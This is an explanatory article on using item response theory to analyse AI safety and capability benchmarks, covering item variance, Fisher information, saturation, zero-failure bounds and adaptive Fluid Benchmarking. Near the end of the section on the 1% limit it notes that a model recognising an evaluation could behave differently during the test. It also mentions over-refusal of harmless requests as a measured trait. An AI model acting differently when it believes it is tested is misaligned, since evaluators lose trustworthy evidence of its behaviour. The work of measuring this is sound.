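# Safety benchmarks whose items are too easy or too hard to tell AI models apart

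## How a test item separates models, and when it cannot

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks. Researchers give it to many models and score them all by the same rules so that they can compare the results. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as whether it can solve a mathematics problem or repair a program. Safety benchmarks measure how a model behaves, such as whether it helps with a harmful request or turns away a harmless one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards, release decisions and marketing among the things that benchmark scores drive.

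A benchmark can compare models only where they respond differently. Many benchmarks no longer separate models, because the models have improved until nearly all of them score close to full marks. Some newer tests start out so hard that nearly all models score near zero. In either case, a reader cannot tell from the almost equal scores whether the models are alike or the test fails to detect their differences. The explanation lies in the individual questions, and the statistics for analyzing them come from psychometrics, the study of mental and educational testing.

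### What counts as a pass

An item is one question, prompt or task in a benchmark, scored on its own. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) divides any evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the model's response to each, and combining the item scores into one number. Evaluators usually take the simplest option at each step: they use all the items, score each response 1 or 0, and report the average.

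A score of 1 means a correct answer on a capability test, but on a safety test it means the response that the benchmark's designers count as safe, which varies a good deal between benchmarks. In the suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, refusing a harmful request generally scores 1. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, so a model scores 1 by answering its prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that tempt people into false answers, a truthful answer scores 1. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) count a correct answer as unsafe on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon.

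Psychometricians call the thing a test measures "ability". On a safety test, ability means only a model's tendency to give the response scored as safe. A model that refused every request would have very high ability on a set of harmful requests and very low ability on OR-Bench-Hard.

Software usually scores the responses. Some benchmarks search each response for stock refusal phrases, while others use a trained classifier or a second language model as judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that language model judges make mistakes. On an item that nearly every model passes, a couple of judging errors could account for most of the recorded failures.

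### Five items and four models

The table below shows an invented benchmark of five items and four models. The set of models under comparison is the cohort.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate p | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
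| Variance p(1−p) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | |
| Pairs of models separated | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | |

Suppose four models take a five-item test, and all of them pass item 1 and fail item 2. Removing both items changes their scores from 4, 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The order and the gaps stay the same because each of these zero-variance items adds the same amount to every model's total, so it can neither break a tie nor create one. Removing them does change the percentage scores, from 80, 60, 40 and 20% to 100, 67, 33 and 0%. Zero-variance items also cost as much to run as any other item.

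The quantity p(1−p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result with pass rate p. It is zero at both extremes and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the cohort passes. If k models out of M pass an item, the item separates k(M−k) pairs of models, which equals M²p(1−p). A cohort of 100 models has 4,950 pairs. An item that 50 models pass separates 2,500 of them. An item that 99 models pass separates 99, so it is useful only for distinguishing the one model that failed from the rest.

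Spagliardi and colleagues discard any item whose variance across models is 0.01 or less before they build shortened versions of benchmarks. Their cohorts range from 29 to 82 models. In a cohort of 82, a single model whose result differs from the rest gives a variance of 0.012, so the filter removes only items on which all 82 models get the same result.

However, p(1−p) treats every even split alike. Suppose half the models pass an item because its answer key is wrong, or because they are all guessing more or less at random. The variance is still 0.25, the maximum, but the item is useless for finding the better models. In practice, Hofmann and colleagues found many wrong labels among the items that separated strong models from weak ones poorly. Telling a useful split from a noisy one requires knowing which models pass, and that takes a statistical model of the test.

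### The two-parameter model

Item response theory, or IRT, is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and items' properties together, from the pattern of passes and failures. The work on AI safety benchmarks mostly uses the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the model taking the test. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, because when θ = b the exponent in the formula is zero and P is one half. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so we can call an item "two units too easy" for a model.

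When a = 1.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty, b, passes 82% of the time, a model two units above passes 95% of the time, and a model three units above passes 99% of the time. The curve is steepest at b and flattens out on both sides.

The one-parameter model, or Rasch model, uses the same formula but gives every item the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this restriction on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, the fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten. The researchers also tried models that add a parameter for lucky guesses and another for careless slips, but neither addition was justified on any benchmark by the stricter of their two criteria for adding parameters.

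A more basic assumption of the 2PL is that one number per model, θ, is enough. Two models with the same overall performance can do well on different items, but the 2PL would give both the same θ-based predictions on every item. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and items as points in a shared space. With overall performance and item easiness held fixed, a shorter distance between a model and an item means a higher chance of a correct response.

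### Estimating an ability

Nobody observes θ, a or b directly, so software estimates them by starting with guesses and adjusting them until the predicted passes match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* has an example small enough to follow by hand. A test-taker answers three items with known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and known discriminations of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, and passes the easiest and hardest but fails the middle one.

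The calculation starts from a guess of θ = 1. At that ability, the formula predicts pass probabilities of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.50, so the failure on the middle item is unexpected and lowers the estimate to 0.23. The next round raises it to 0.32, where it stays. In each round, a pass raises the estimate in proportion to a(1−P), and a failure lowers it in proportion to aP. A pass that was 99% certain beforehand therefore barely raises the estimate.

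If a test-taker passes every item, the estimate of their ability goes to infinity because no response pulls it down. A score of zero sends it to minus infinity. Baker says the software has to detect both cases and drop the test-taker from the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that items have the same problem. If an item is so easy or so hard that every test-taker gets the same result, the estimate of its difficulty goes to minus or plus infinity, respectively.

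When a model passes every item, its responses alone put no upper limit on its estimated ability. Studies of AI models get around this with a prior, an assumption made in advance about where the values are likely to lie. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve centred on zero, which keeps every estimate finite. This is a sensible repair, but the limit on a perfect scorer's estimate then comes from the prior, which matters when interpreting fine distinctions among near-perfect models.

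Small cohorts also make discrimination hard to estimate, so some of the items that look best in any one study do so by luck. Tests for people often have thousands of takers, whereas a benchmark may have far more items than models to try them on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their cohort in half at random, fitted the 2PL to each half, and looked at the 25 items that seemed most discriminating in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. They kept 68% when the fit also used priors on the item parameters.

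### How much one answer narrows the estimate

The idea that a predictable answer is nearly worthless has an exact form, Fisher information. It measures how much an item's answer narrows the estimate of a model's ability. Two things go into it. One is how fast the chance of passing changes as ability changes, which is the slope of the curve, aP(1−P). The other is how much a single pass-or-fail result varies by chance, which is P(1−P). Information is the slope squared divided by the chance variation:

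I = [aP(1−P)]² / [P(1−P)] = a²P(1−P)

The P(1−P) here has the same form as the p(1−p) in the table of five items, but P is the chance that one particular model passes, while p is the share of a cohort that passes. An item's information therefore depends on which model takes it.

With a = 1.5, the information falls off like this:

| Distance between the model's ability and the item's difficulty | Chance of the more likely result | Information |
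|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.336 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.102 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.006 |

An item that is too easy for a model provides as little information about its ability as one that is too hard by the same amount. For a model at θ = 0, an item at b = −3 (which it will almost surely pass) and an item at b = 3 (which it will almost surely fail) each provide 0.024 units of information. One item at b = 0 provides as much as 23 items at either of those difficulties.

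Discrimination cuts both ways here. Because a enters as a square, doubling it quadruples the information at the item's own difficulty, from 0.5625 to 2.25. But a sharper curve also flattens sooner, and at a distance of three units the doubled item carries only about 0.001, far less than the blunter one. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, shows the same pattern in plots: the higher the discrimination, the taller and narrower the information curve. (Tan's formula has an extra scaling constant of 1.7, so that an item with a = 1.5 peaks at 1.63. The difference is one of units.)

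The information in a whole test is the sum over its items. The sum is valid if the items are independent once ability is fixed, meaning that passing one doesn't make a model of given ability any likelier to pass another. Ten rewordings of one prompt would break that condition, and adding up their information would overstate the total. The standard error of the ability estimate, its typical margin of error, is then

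standard error = 1 / √information

In Baker's three-item case, the information is 0.66 and the standard error is 1.23, which is larger than the gap between neighbouring items on that test.

### Two tests of 100 items

Two invented tests each have 100 items, all with a = 1.5. The split test has 48 items at b = −3, 48 at b = +3 and 4 at b = 0. The centred test has all 100 at b = 0. A model at θ = 0 takes both.

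| | Split test | Centred test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at θ = 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Expected score at θ = 0.5 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
| Information at θ = 0 | 4.6 | 56.25 |
| Standard error at θ = 0 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Information at θ = 3 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Standard error at θ = 3 | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The model's expected score is 50 points on both tests, so the average does not show that the centred test measures the model more than three times as precisely as the split test. On the split test, the 4 middle items supply nearly half of the information (2.25 of 4.6 units), and the other 96 items supply the rest. A designer using only items at ±3 would need about 2,300 of them to match the centred test.

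Raising a model's ability from 0 to 0.5 increases its expected score by 17.9 points on the centred test but by only 1.6 points on the split test.

The split test's score is less noisy than the centred test's, since 96 of its results are nearly certain in advance. Chance moves a model's score by about 1.4 points (one standard deviation) on the split test and by 5 points on the centred one. But the half-unit improvement's effect on the score shrinks much more than the noise does, so the improvement is worth only 1.1 standard deviations on the split test, against 3.6 on the centred test. A real comparison is harder still because both models' scores carry error. For two models at 0 and 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.65 on the split test, larger than the difference itself, and about 0.20 on the centred test.

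No real benchmark is as lopsided as the split test, which has no items between its extremes and its middle. Real items are more spread out in difficulty and vary in discrimination. The example isolates one problem, which is that the number of items in a benchmark can be a very poor guide to how many of them help distinguish a given model from others.

### Ceilings, floors and the choice of cohort

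The last two rows of the table show the opposite result. For a model at θ = 3, the split test is much better, because 48 of its items are exactly at the model's level, while every item on the centred test is three units too easy.

In a ceiling effect, models bunch together at the top of the score range because they pass nearly every item. On the centred test, a model at θ = 3 has an expected score of 98.9 points and a model at θ = 4 has one of 99.8. That full unit of ability adds less than one point, whereas half a unit added almost 18 points in the middle of the range. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom, where models at θ = −3 and θ = −4 have expected scores of 1.1 and 0.2 points. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models reach the ceiling and it can no longer separate them, and some have built indices to measure saturation.

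An item's usefulness therefore depends on which models take it. If an item with b = 0 and a = 1.5 is given to two small models at −0.5 and 0.5, the stronger model passes and the weaker one fails in about 46 runs out of 100. The reverse happens in about 10, and the two tie in the rest. Two of the strongest models, at 3 and 4, are also one unit apart, but the same item separates them correctly in only about 1 run out of 100.

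Hofmann and colleagues simulated a language model in training, with its ability rising steadily from −7 to +7 over 50 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they calculated how informative each item was in HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. Adaptive testing builds on this observation by choosing each next item according to the model's answers so far.

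Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their fitted parameters are specific to the models they evaluated and should not be read as intrinsic properties of the items. Textbook accounts of IRT can seem to contradict this. According to *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, an item's pass rate changes with the group (0.3 in a weak group and 0.8 in a strong one, for example), but its difficulty b should not. The reasoning is that the two groups cover different parts of the same curve, so fitting the curve to either group should recover the same a and b.

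The invariance the textbook describes applies to the underlying values, and estimates still vary from sample to sample. It also requires that the item measure the same trait in both groups and that the test suit the population, which nobody can assume when one group is small open models and the other is the latest commercial systems. In practice, the zero point of the scale usually comes from the cohort, so "b = 0" means roughly "an even chance for an average model in this study". If every model in the cohort is far above an item's difficulty, the data contain little information about where the item's curve bends.

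A count of uninformative items means little unless we know which models were tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with 5,255 items and kept 5,067. They removed fewer than 4%, either because the results didn't vary across models or because there were no usable responses. Their 192 models ranged from 1 billion to around 1 trillion parameters, and in so broad a group at least one weak model will nearly always fail an easy item. If only the ten strongest models were compared, the number of items with the same result for every model could be far higher.

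### Ranking models and checking a standard

All of this concerns ranking one model against another. Some tests instead check whether a model meets a fixed standard. A driving test, for example, exists to keep out people who can't drive, and a day when everyone passes is no evidence that it has stopped doing so.

A safety benchmark can still put an upper limit on a model's failure rate when the model passes every item. Suppose the model responds unsafely to a fraction f of all requests of some kind, and a tester draws n such requests at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1−f)ⁿ. With n = 300, that chance is 5% when f is 0.99% and lower when f is higher, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 requests can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence.

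When a model fails none of n items, a general shortcut often called the rule of three sets the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) offered the rule, for n above 30, as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. By this rule, no failures on the 400 items of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, would put the failure rate below 0.75%, and no failures on the 100 items of SimpleSafetyTest would put it below 3%. One failure in 300 items raises the limit only from 1% to about 1.6%.

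A run with no failures does little to rank models, however. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 300 items about 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% does so about 22% of the time. If both pass every item, the test gives them the same upper limit of 1% on their failure rate.

That limit may also be too loose. A rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 harmful answers in a million requests of the kind tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* argues that models that look safe in testing often have harmful outputs that are rare but would still occur at the scale of real deployment. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 items with no harmful answers.

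The same arithmetic applies when a model fails every item. A developer who wants evidence that a model lacks some dangerous skill may use a rule-out test, in which failure is the reassuring result. If the model fails all 300 tasks in such a test, its success rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 1%.

Ranking models and checking them against a standard require different sets of test items. To rank models with fewer items, a designer drops those that every model passes and keeps those on which models disagree. The shortened test over-represents contentious requests, so its failure rate no longer estimates the rate over the whole range of requests. Checking models against a standard requires a fair sample of that range, including the items that no model in the cohort has failed recently.

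### What the 1% limit assumes

The limit depends on conditions that safety benchmarks often don't meet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule of three lists the formal ones as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Items that repeat each other are not independent. If a benchmark's 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, a run with no failures may give little more evidence than 30 independent items would, which raises the limit to nearly 10%.

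The requirement of constant probability can be met even though some prompts are much more likely than others to draw a harmful answer. If the tester picks prompts at random from the full range, each pick has the same overall chance of producing a failure. Picking at random is harder. Researchers write or collect benchmark items, and few could say what population the items represent. Attackers search for prompts that work rather than picking them at random. The limit also doesn't hold if the developer trained the model on the benchmark's own items, since the model's behaviour on those is weak evidence of its behaviour on others.

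The scorer also has to catch the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly events were detected before interpreting a report of zero events. If an automated judge misses half of all harmful answers, finding none in 300 answers limits the true rate to 2% instead of 1%.

Language models add a complication because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models repeatedly on fixed prompts and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. It concludes that three or fewer tries per prompt cannot establish how reliable a model is in repeated use. One try on each of 300 randomly drawn prompts still gives a fair estimate of the failure rate per request,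 but it doesn't measure the risk when a user keeps trying the same prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of drawing at least one.

Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model that recognises an evaluation could change its behaviour during the test and still get a plausible score. A longer run of clean items would not rule this out.

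## Fluid Benchmarking and the choice of questions to match a model

An item's information depends on which model takes it, so a test that gives every model the same items wastes many of them. In human testing, computerized adaptive testing addresses this problem by choosing each question based on the answers so far. Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this method to language models. By then, researchers had spent several years looking for ways to run fewer items.

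### From unequal examples to short benchmarks

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, used a thought experiment to argue for weighting items differently. A leaderboard's items are one third easy (difficulties from 0 to 1), one third medium (2 to 3) and one third hard (6 to 7). The leader, Ken, has an ability of 4, and his rival Burt has an ability of 2. Accuracy correctly puts Ken ahead. But a newcomer with an ability of 5 would mostly pass and fail the same items as Ken, so they couldn't reliably overtake him. A newcomer would need an ability above 6 to do that.

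Rodriguez and colleagues also tried item selection on real data from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with 11,873 items and 161 systems. They fitted item parameters to 80% of the systems, then tried to rank the rest using as few items as possible. With small samples, choosing items by Fisher information generally gave a ranking closer to the ranking from all the items than choosing at random did. Choosing the hardest items was worse than random, presumably because nearly every system fails them. Choosing by Fisher information also did poorly at the very start, and the researchers suspect that the early ability estimates were too unstable to guide it.

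The next projects aimed to shorten whole benchmarks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) replaced the 14,000 items of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with 100. They grouped items that models tend to pass or fail together, kept one from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. Their best method also used IRT to estimate a new model's ability from the items it had taken, then predict its chance of passing each of the others. For models released after the ones used to build the short test, the predicted MMLU score was within 1.9 percentage points of the real one on average.

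In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used a much larger cohort of more than 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They reduced the leaderboard's six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858, just under 3%. Before fitting anything, they dropped items that more than 95% of models passed. The short version reproduced scores with a typical error of 1.24 points for each benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six.

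In a side result, Kipnis and colleagues found that random subsets of up to 200 items could reconstruct a benchmark's full score with a median error below 3 points. They infer that few items are uninformative and that many provide the same information as others. So even if a benchmark can be shortened by 97%, it doesn't follow that 97% of its items are too easy or too hard. Their cohort of models was also very broad. A one-point error hardly matters across a whole leaderboard, but it can be larger than the gap between the two best models.

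### Choosing the next item

Both of these short benchmarks are static subsets, fixed selections that every model takes. Fluid Benchmarking gives each model its own selection, in five steps:

1. Collect item-by-item results from models that have already taken the benchmark, and fit the 2PL to them. This gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which then stay fixed.
2. Start the new model at an ability estimate that comes from the prior alone. Every model therefore gets the same first item.
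3. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and give the model the item with the most.
4. Score the response and estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the items reach a fixed number or the standard error is small enough.

The table below shows four rounds for a weak model and a strong model, using invented numbers. The items in the pool are spaced 0.1 apart in difficulty, and all have a = 1.5. The prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

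| Round | Weak model: item difficulty | Result | New estimate | Strong model: item difficulty | Result | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | Fail | −0.49 | 0.0 | Pass | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.5 | Fail | −0.87 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.87 |
| 3 | −0.9 | Pass | −0.58 | 0.9 | Pass | 1.19 |
| 4 | −0.6 | Fail | −0.82 | 1.2 | Fail | 0.94 |

After the first item, the two models have no items in common. The weak model's fifth item would have a difficulty of −0.8. The strong model's would have a difficulty of 1.0, because it has already taken the item at 0.9. Each model's estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 at this point, including the prior's contribution, and reducing it to 0.2 would take a little over 40 well-matched items in all.

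The program is designed to select items that each model has an even chance of passing, so both models' pass rates move toward about 50%. Percentages correct are therefore useless for comparing them, and the final score has to be the ability estimate, θ.

Items in a real pool vary in discrimination (a), so the program will often choose a more discriminating item over the one whose difficulty is closest to the model's ability. For example, an item with a = 2 gives more information than a perfectly matched item with a = 1.5 as long as its difficulty is within about 0.8 of the model's ability.

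### Six training runs

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on models in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during this stage. Later checkpoints should generally be better than earlier ones, so researchers expect a good measurement to show improvement over training.

The six models were Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B and K2-65B, where "B" stands for billions of parameters. The evaluation used between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each. The benchmarks were the six from the Open LLM Leaderboard: MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The item parameters came from 102 other models on the leaderboard, none closely related to the test models.

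Hofmann and colleagues compared Fluid Benchmarking with five earlier methods of shortening benchmarks or making them harder, including tinyBenchmarks and metabench. They also compared it with two versions of random item selection. One reported accuracy on the selected items, which is common practice. The other reported an IRT ability estimate, as Fluid Benchmarking does, so any gain over this version had to come from how Fluid Benchmarking chose items.

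The researchers measured quality in three ways, each at several test lengths. For validity, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar capability, and recorded how many places off the prediction was. For variance, they added up the size of every rise and fall in the score between checkpoints and divided by the net change over the run, so a steady climb would give a value of about 1. For saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before it.

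| Items | Method | Rank error (lower is better) | Variation (lower is better) | Correlation with training order (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 29.0 | 0.47 |
| 10 | Random, IRT ability | 14.1 | 18.2 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0.76 |
| 50 | Random, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| 50 | Random, IRT ability | 11.1 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| 50 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
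| 500 | Random, accuracy | 9.1 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| 500 | Random, IRT ability | 8.4 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Fluid Benchmarking | 8.3 | 4.9 | 0.88 |

Hofmann and colleagues' main efficiency result is that Fluid Benchmarking beat random selection on validity and variance on MMLU with a fiftieth of the items. The averages above support a smaller, tenfold reduction in items, since 50 chosen items beat 500 random ones on all three measures. Ten chosen items come close to 500 random ones but don't quite match them.

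Most of Fluid Benchmarking's improvement in validity comes from replacing accuracy with an ability estimate. By 500 items, the choice of items adds almost nothing to validity, but it still reduces variance. Switching to the ability scale with 500 random items made the scores slightly noisier, and choosing the items then cut the variation by more than half.

The same difference appears in comparisons with earlier short benchmarks. With the same number of items, metabench was about as valid as Fluid Benchmarking (8.7 against 8.6), but its scores varied more than three times as much over a training run. Variation was 30.5 for the 100 items of tinyBenchmarks, worse than the 19.8 for 100 random items scored by accuracy. Other researchers had already criticised IRT-based short tests for this variation. Hofmann and colleagues confirm the problem but attribute it to the fixed selection of items.

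The clearest result on saturation comes from OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag. Over the last 30% of training, the model's estimated ability on 500 selected items kept rising to the end. Its accuracy on 500 random items was high and fluctuated around the same level, which on its own would suggest that the model had stopped improving or that the benchmark could no longer measure improvement. HellaSwag still contained items that could measure it, but in the random sample they were outnumbered by items the model nearly always passed.

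Selection also avoided mislabelled questions. Based on labels that a separate project had checked by hand, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while a selected set contained 0.01. Questions with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so they are rarely the most informative.

A fixed test length was also wasteful. In one run, the researchers stopped each test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. With this rule, OLMo1-7B needed around 20 HellaSwag items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

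These are strong results for monitoring fairly small models while they train. Hofmann and colleagues left out models with further training after pretraining, which are the kind people use as assistants. They expect the method to carry over, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have since tried adaptive testing on safety benchmarks.

### When the pool runs out

An adaptive test can select informative items only if the pool contains them. Suppose a benchmark's hardest items are all two units below a model's ability. The test would correctly select these items, but with a = 1.5, each would supply only 0.102 units of information. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take about 240 of them, compared with a little over 40 items matched to the model's ability. If the hardest items were three units below, it would take nearly 1,000.

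Hofmann and colleagues describe the same problem at the other end of the scale. If none of the 102 models answered certain items correctly, the fit gives all those items the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all 102 will quickly reach these items. Some may be only slightly too hard for the older models and others far too hard, but the fitted parameters don't distinguish them, so the choice among them is arbitrary. The researchers recommend refitting regularly with results from newer models. This helps as long as some newer models correctly answer items that others miss. After that, someone has to write new items.

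*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explores another approach, examining how a model solves items it is known to pass. The paper uses the three strongest models of the preceding half-year to divide a domain's items into saturated and unsaturated ones. A judging procedure then has to predict a model's ability on the unsaturated items from transcripts of its correct solutions to at most 100 saturated ones. Two models that pass the same items might still solve them differently, and pass-or-fail scoring does not record that difference.

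### Too few models to calibrate the items

All of this relies on the fitted difficulties and discriminations, and there is considerable doubt about whether they can be trusted. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that psychometricians developed the standard software for estimating them for human tests, which have many test-takers and comparatively few questions. AI benchmarks have comparatively few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered instead of following a bell curve.

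To see how much this matters, they took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated results from them. In a simulation the true values are known, so the researchers could check how well each tool recovered them. They covered 18,000 conditions, with three kinds of IRT model and four estimation tools:

- Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method for human tests, averages over all the abilities each test-taker might have and looks for the item parameters that best explain the results.
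- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Hofmann and colleagues used, draws a long series of plausible values for every parameter.
- Variational inference, which Rodriguez and colleagues used, fits a simpler distribution that approximates the one Monte Carlo would explore.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural estimator, of the kind that Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, developed, trains one network to represent models and another to represent items.

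Jiang and colleagues found that the classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones still run, but they can give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few models or the models' abilities aren't normally distributed. A researcher testing a few models on a large benchmark may therefore have no estimator that is both feasible and reliable.

Large benchmarks strain the software because the 2PL has two parameters per item, which comes to about 28,000 for MMLU alone. Adding items doesn't make the existing ones much easier to calibrate. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the precision of an item's parameters depends mainly on the number of test-takers. Hofmann and colleagues estimated each MMLU item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models.

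A hard item's difficulty, b, takes more models to estimate precisely than an average item's. For a rough calculation, suppose that 100 models have abilities that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that these abilities and the item's discrimination of 1.5 are known exactly. The standard error of b is then about 0.16 for an item of average difficulty and about 0.42 for an item at b = 3. The hard item's error is larger because only about 3 of the 100 models pass it, so one lucky pass changes the estimate a lot. Matching the average item's precision would take about 700 models. In practice, the abilities and the discrimination also have to be estimated, so the real errors are larger.

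Clustering makes this worse. Suppose a cohort has 80 weak models, 20 strong ones and none in between, and all the strong models pass an item that all the weak ones fail. The item's difficulty could lie almost anywhere between the two groups' ability levels, and its discrimination could be high or extremely high. All these possibilities fit the results about equally well, so the estimates depend on the prior.

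Models are also related to each other in ways that human test-takers mostly aren't. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside a game engine, fitted a 2PL to 13 models and 84 tasks. Its analysis doesn't treat the 13 models as independent because those from the same family resembled each other so much. In 54.7% of model-task pairs, the model passed every attempt or failed every attempt.

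Adaptive testing is especially vulnerable to errors in item estimates because it uses those estimates to choose items. Information rises with the square of discrimination, so the program tends to choose items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are high by chance. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' split-half check on AdvBench, the items that looked best had only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Such items would supply about 8% of the calculated information at their own difficulty, and the standard error would be more than three times as large as reported. When the fit used priors, the items kept 68% of their apparent discrimination, which would still leave only about 46% of the information.

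### What a small cohort can support

Some uses don't depend on IRT. Anyone can count the items that all models in a cohort pass or all fail, and drop them without changing the ranking.

Predicting a full score from a short test is also fairly reliable, because researchers can check the predictions against models not used to build the test, as Maia Polo and colleagues and Kipnis and colleagues both did. Kipnis and colleagues criticise tinyBenchmarks for fitting far more parameters than 395 models could support, with up to 15 separate abilities per model. But a method can predict total scores well even when many of its item parameters are inaccurate, since errors on individual items partly cancel out.

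The same defence applies to much of Fluid Benchmarking. Its gains in validity and variance were measured on models that weren't used to fit the item parameters, so they are evidence that the parameters were good enough to produce those gains. They don't show that the difficulty estimate for any one item is right, or that the standard errors are. Using the standard error to decide when to stop therefore has less support than running a fixed number of items and checking the results on new models.

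*OpenGameEval* found that changing the prior changed the scale of its estimates but not the order of the models, so it reports only the order. That order could still depend on which 13 models were in the cohort. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that rankings from small cohorts were unreliable. Rankings of closely matched models are the most vulnerable. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail items with different discriminations. If those discriminations are mostly noise, the difference in ability estimates is mostly noise too.

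Claims about single items are the least reliable. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applied IRT to 398 HarmBench items using 81 models, a typical number for a safety study. Results from that many models may show that a benchmark has many easy items, but they are weak evidence that a particular prompt is highly discriminating.

Researchers can check whether their results are suitable for a one-parameter fit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses some basic thresholds for this. One is that the average of 4p(1−p) over the items, where p is an item's pass rate, must be at least 0.3. This average is 1 if every item has a pass rate of 50%, about 0.3 if every item has a pass rate of 8% or 92%, and 0 if every item has a pass rate of 0% or 100%. Other checks rank the models and items by their overall success rates and require that no more than 30% of comparisons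 contradict the expected order. The study also checks whether the estimation software has settled on stable values. These thresholds would catch a badly saturated benchmark, but passing them doesn't guarantee accurate parameters for each item.

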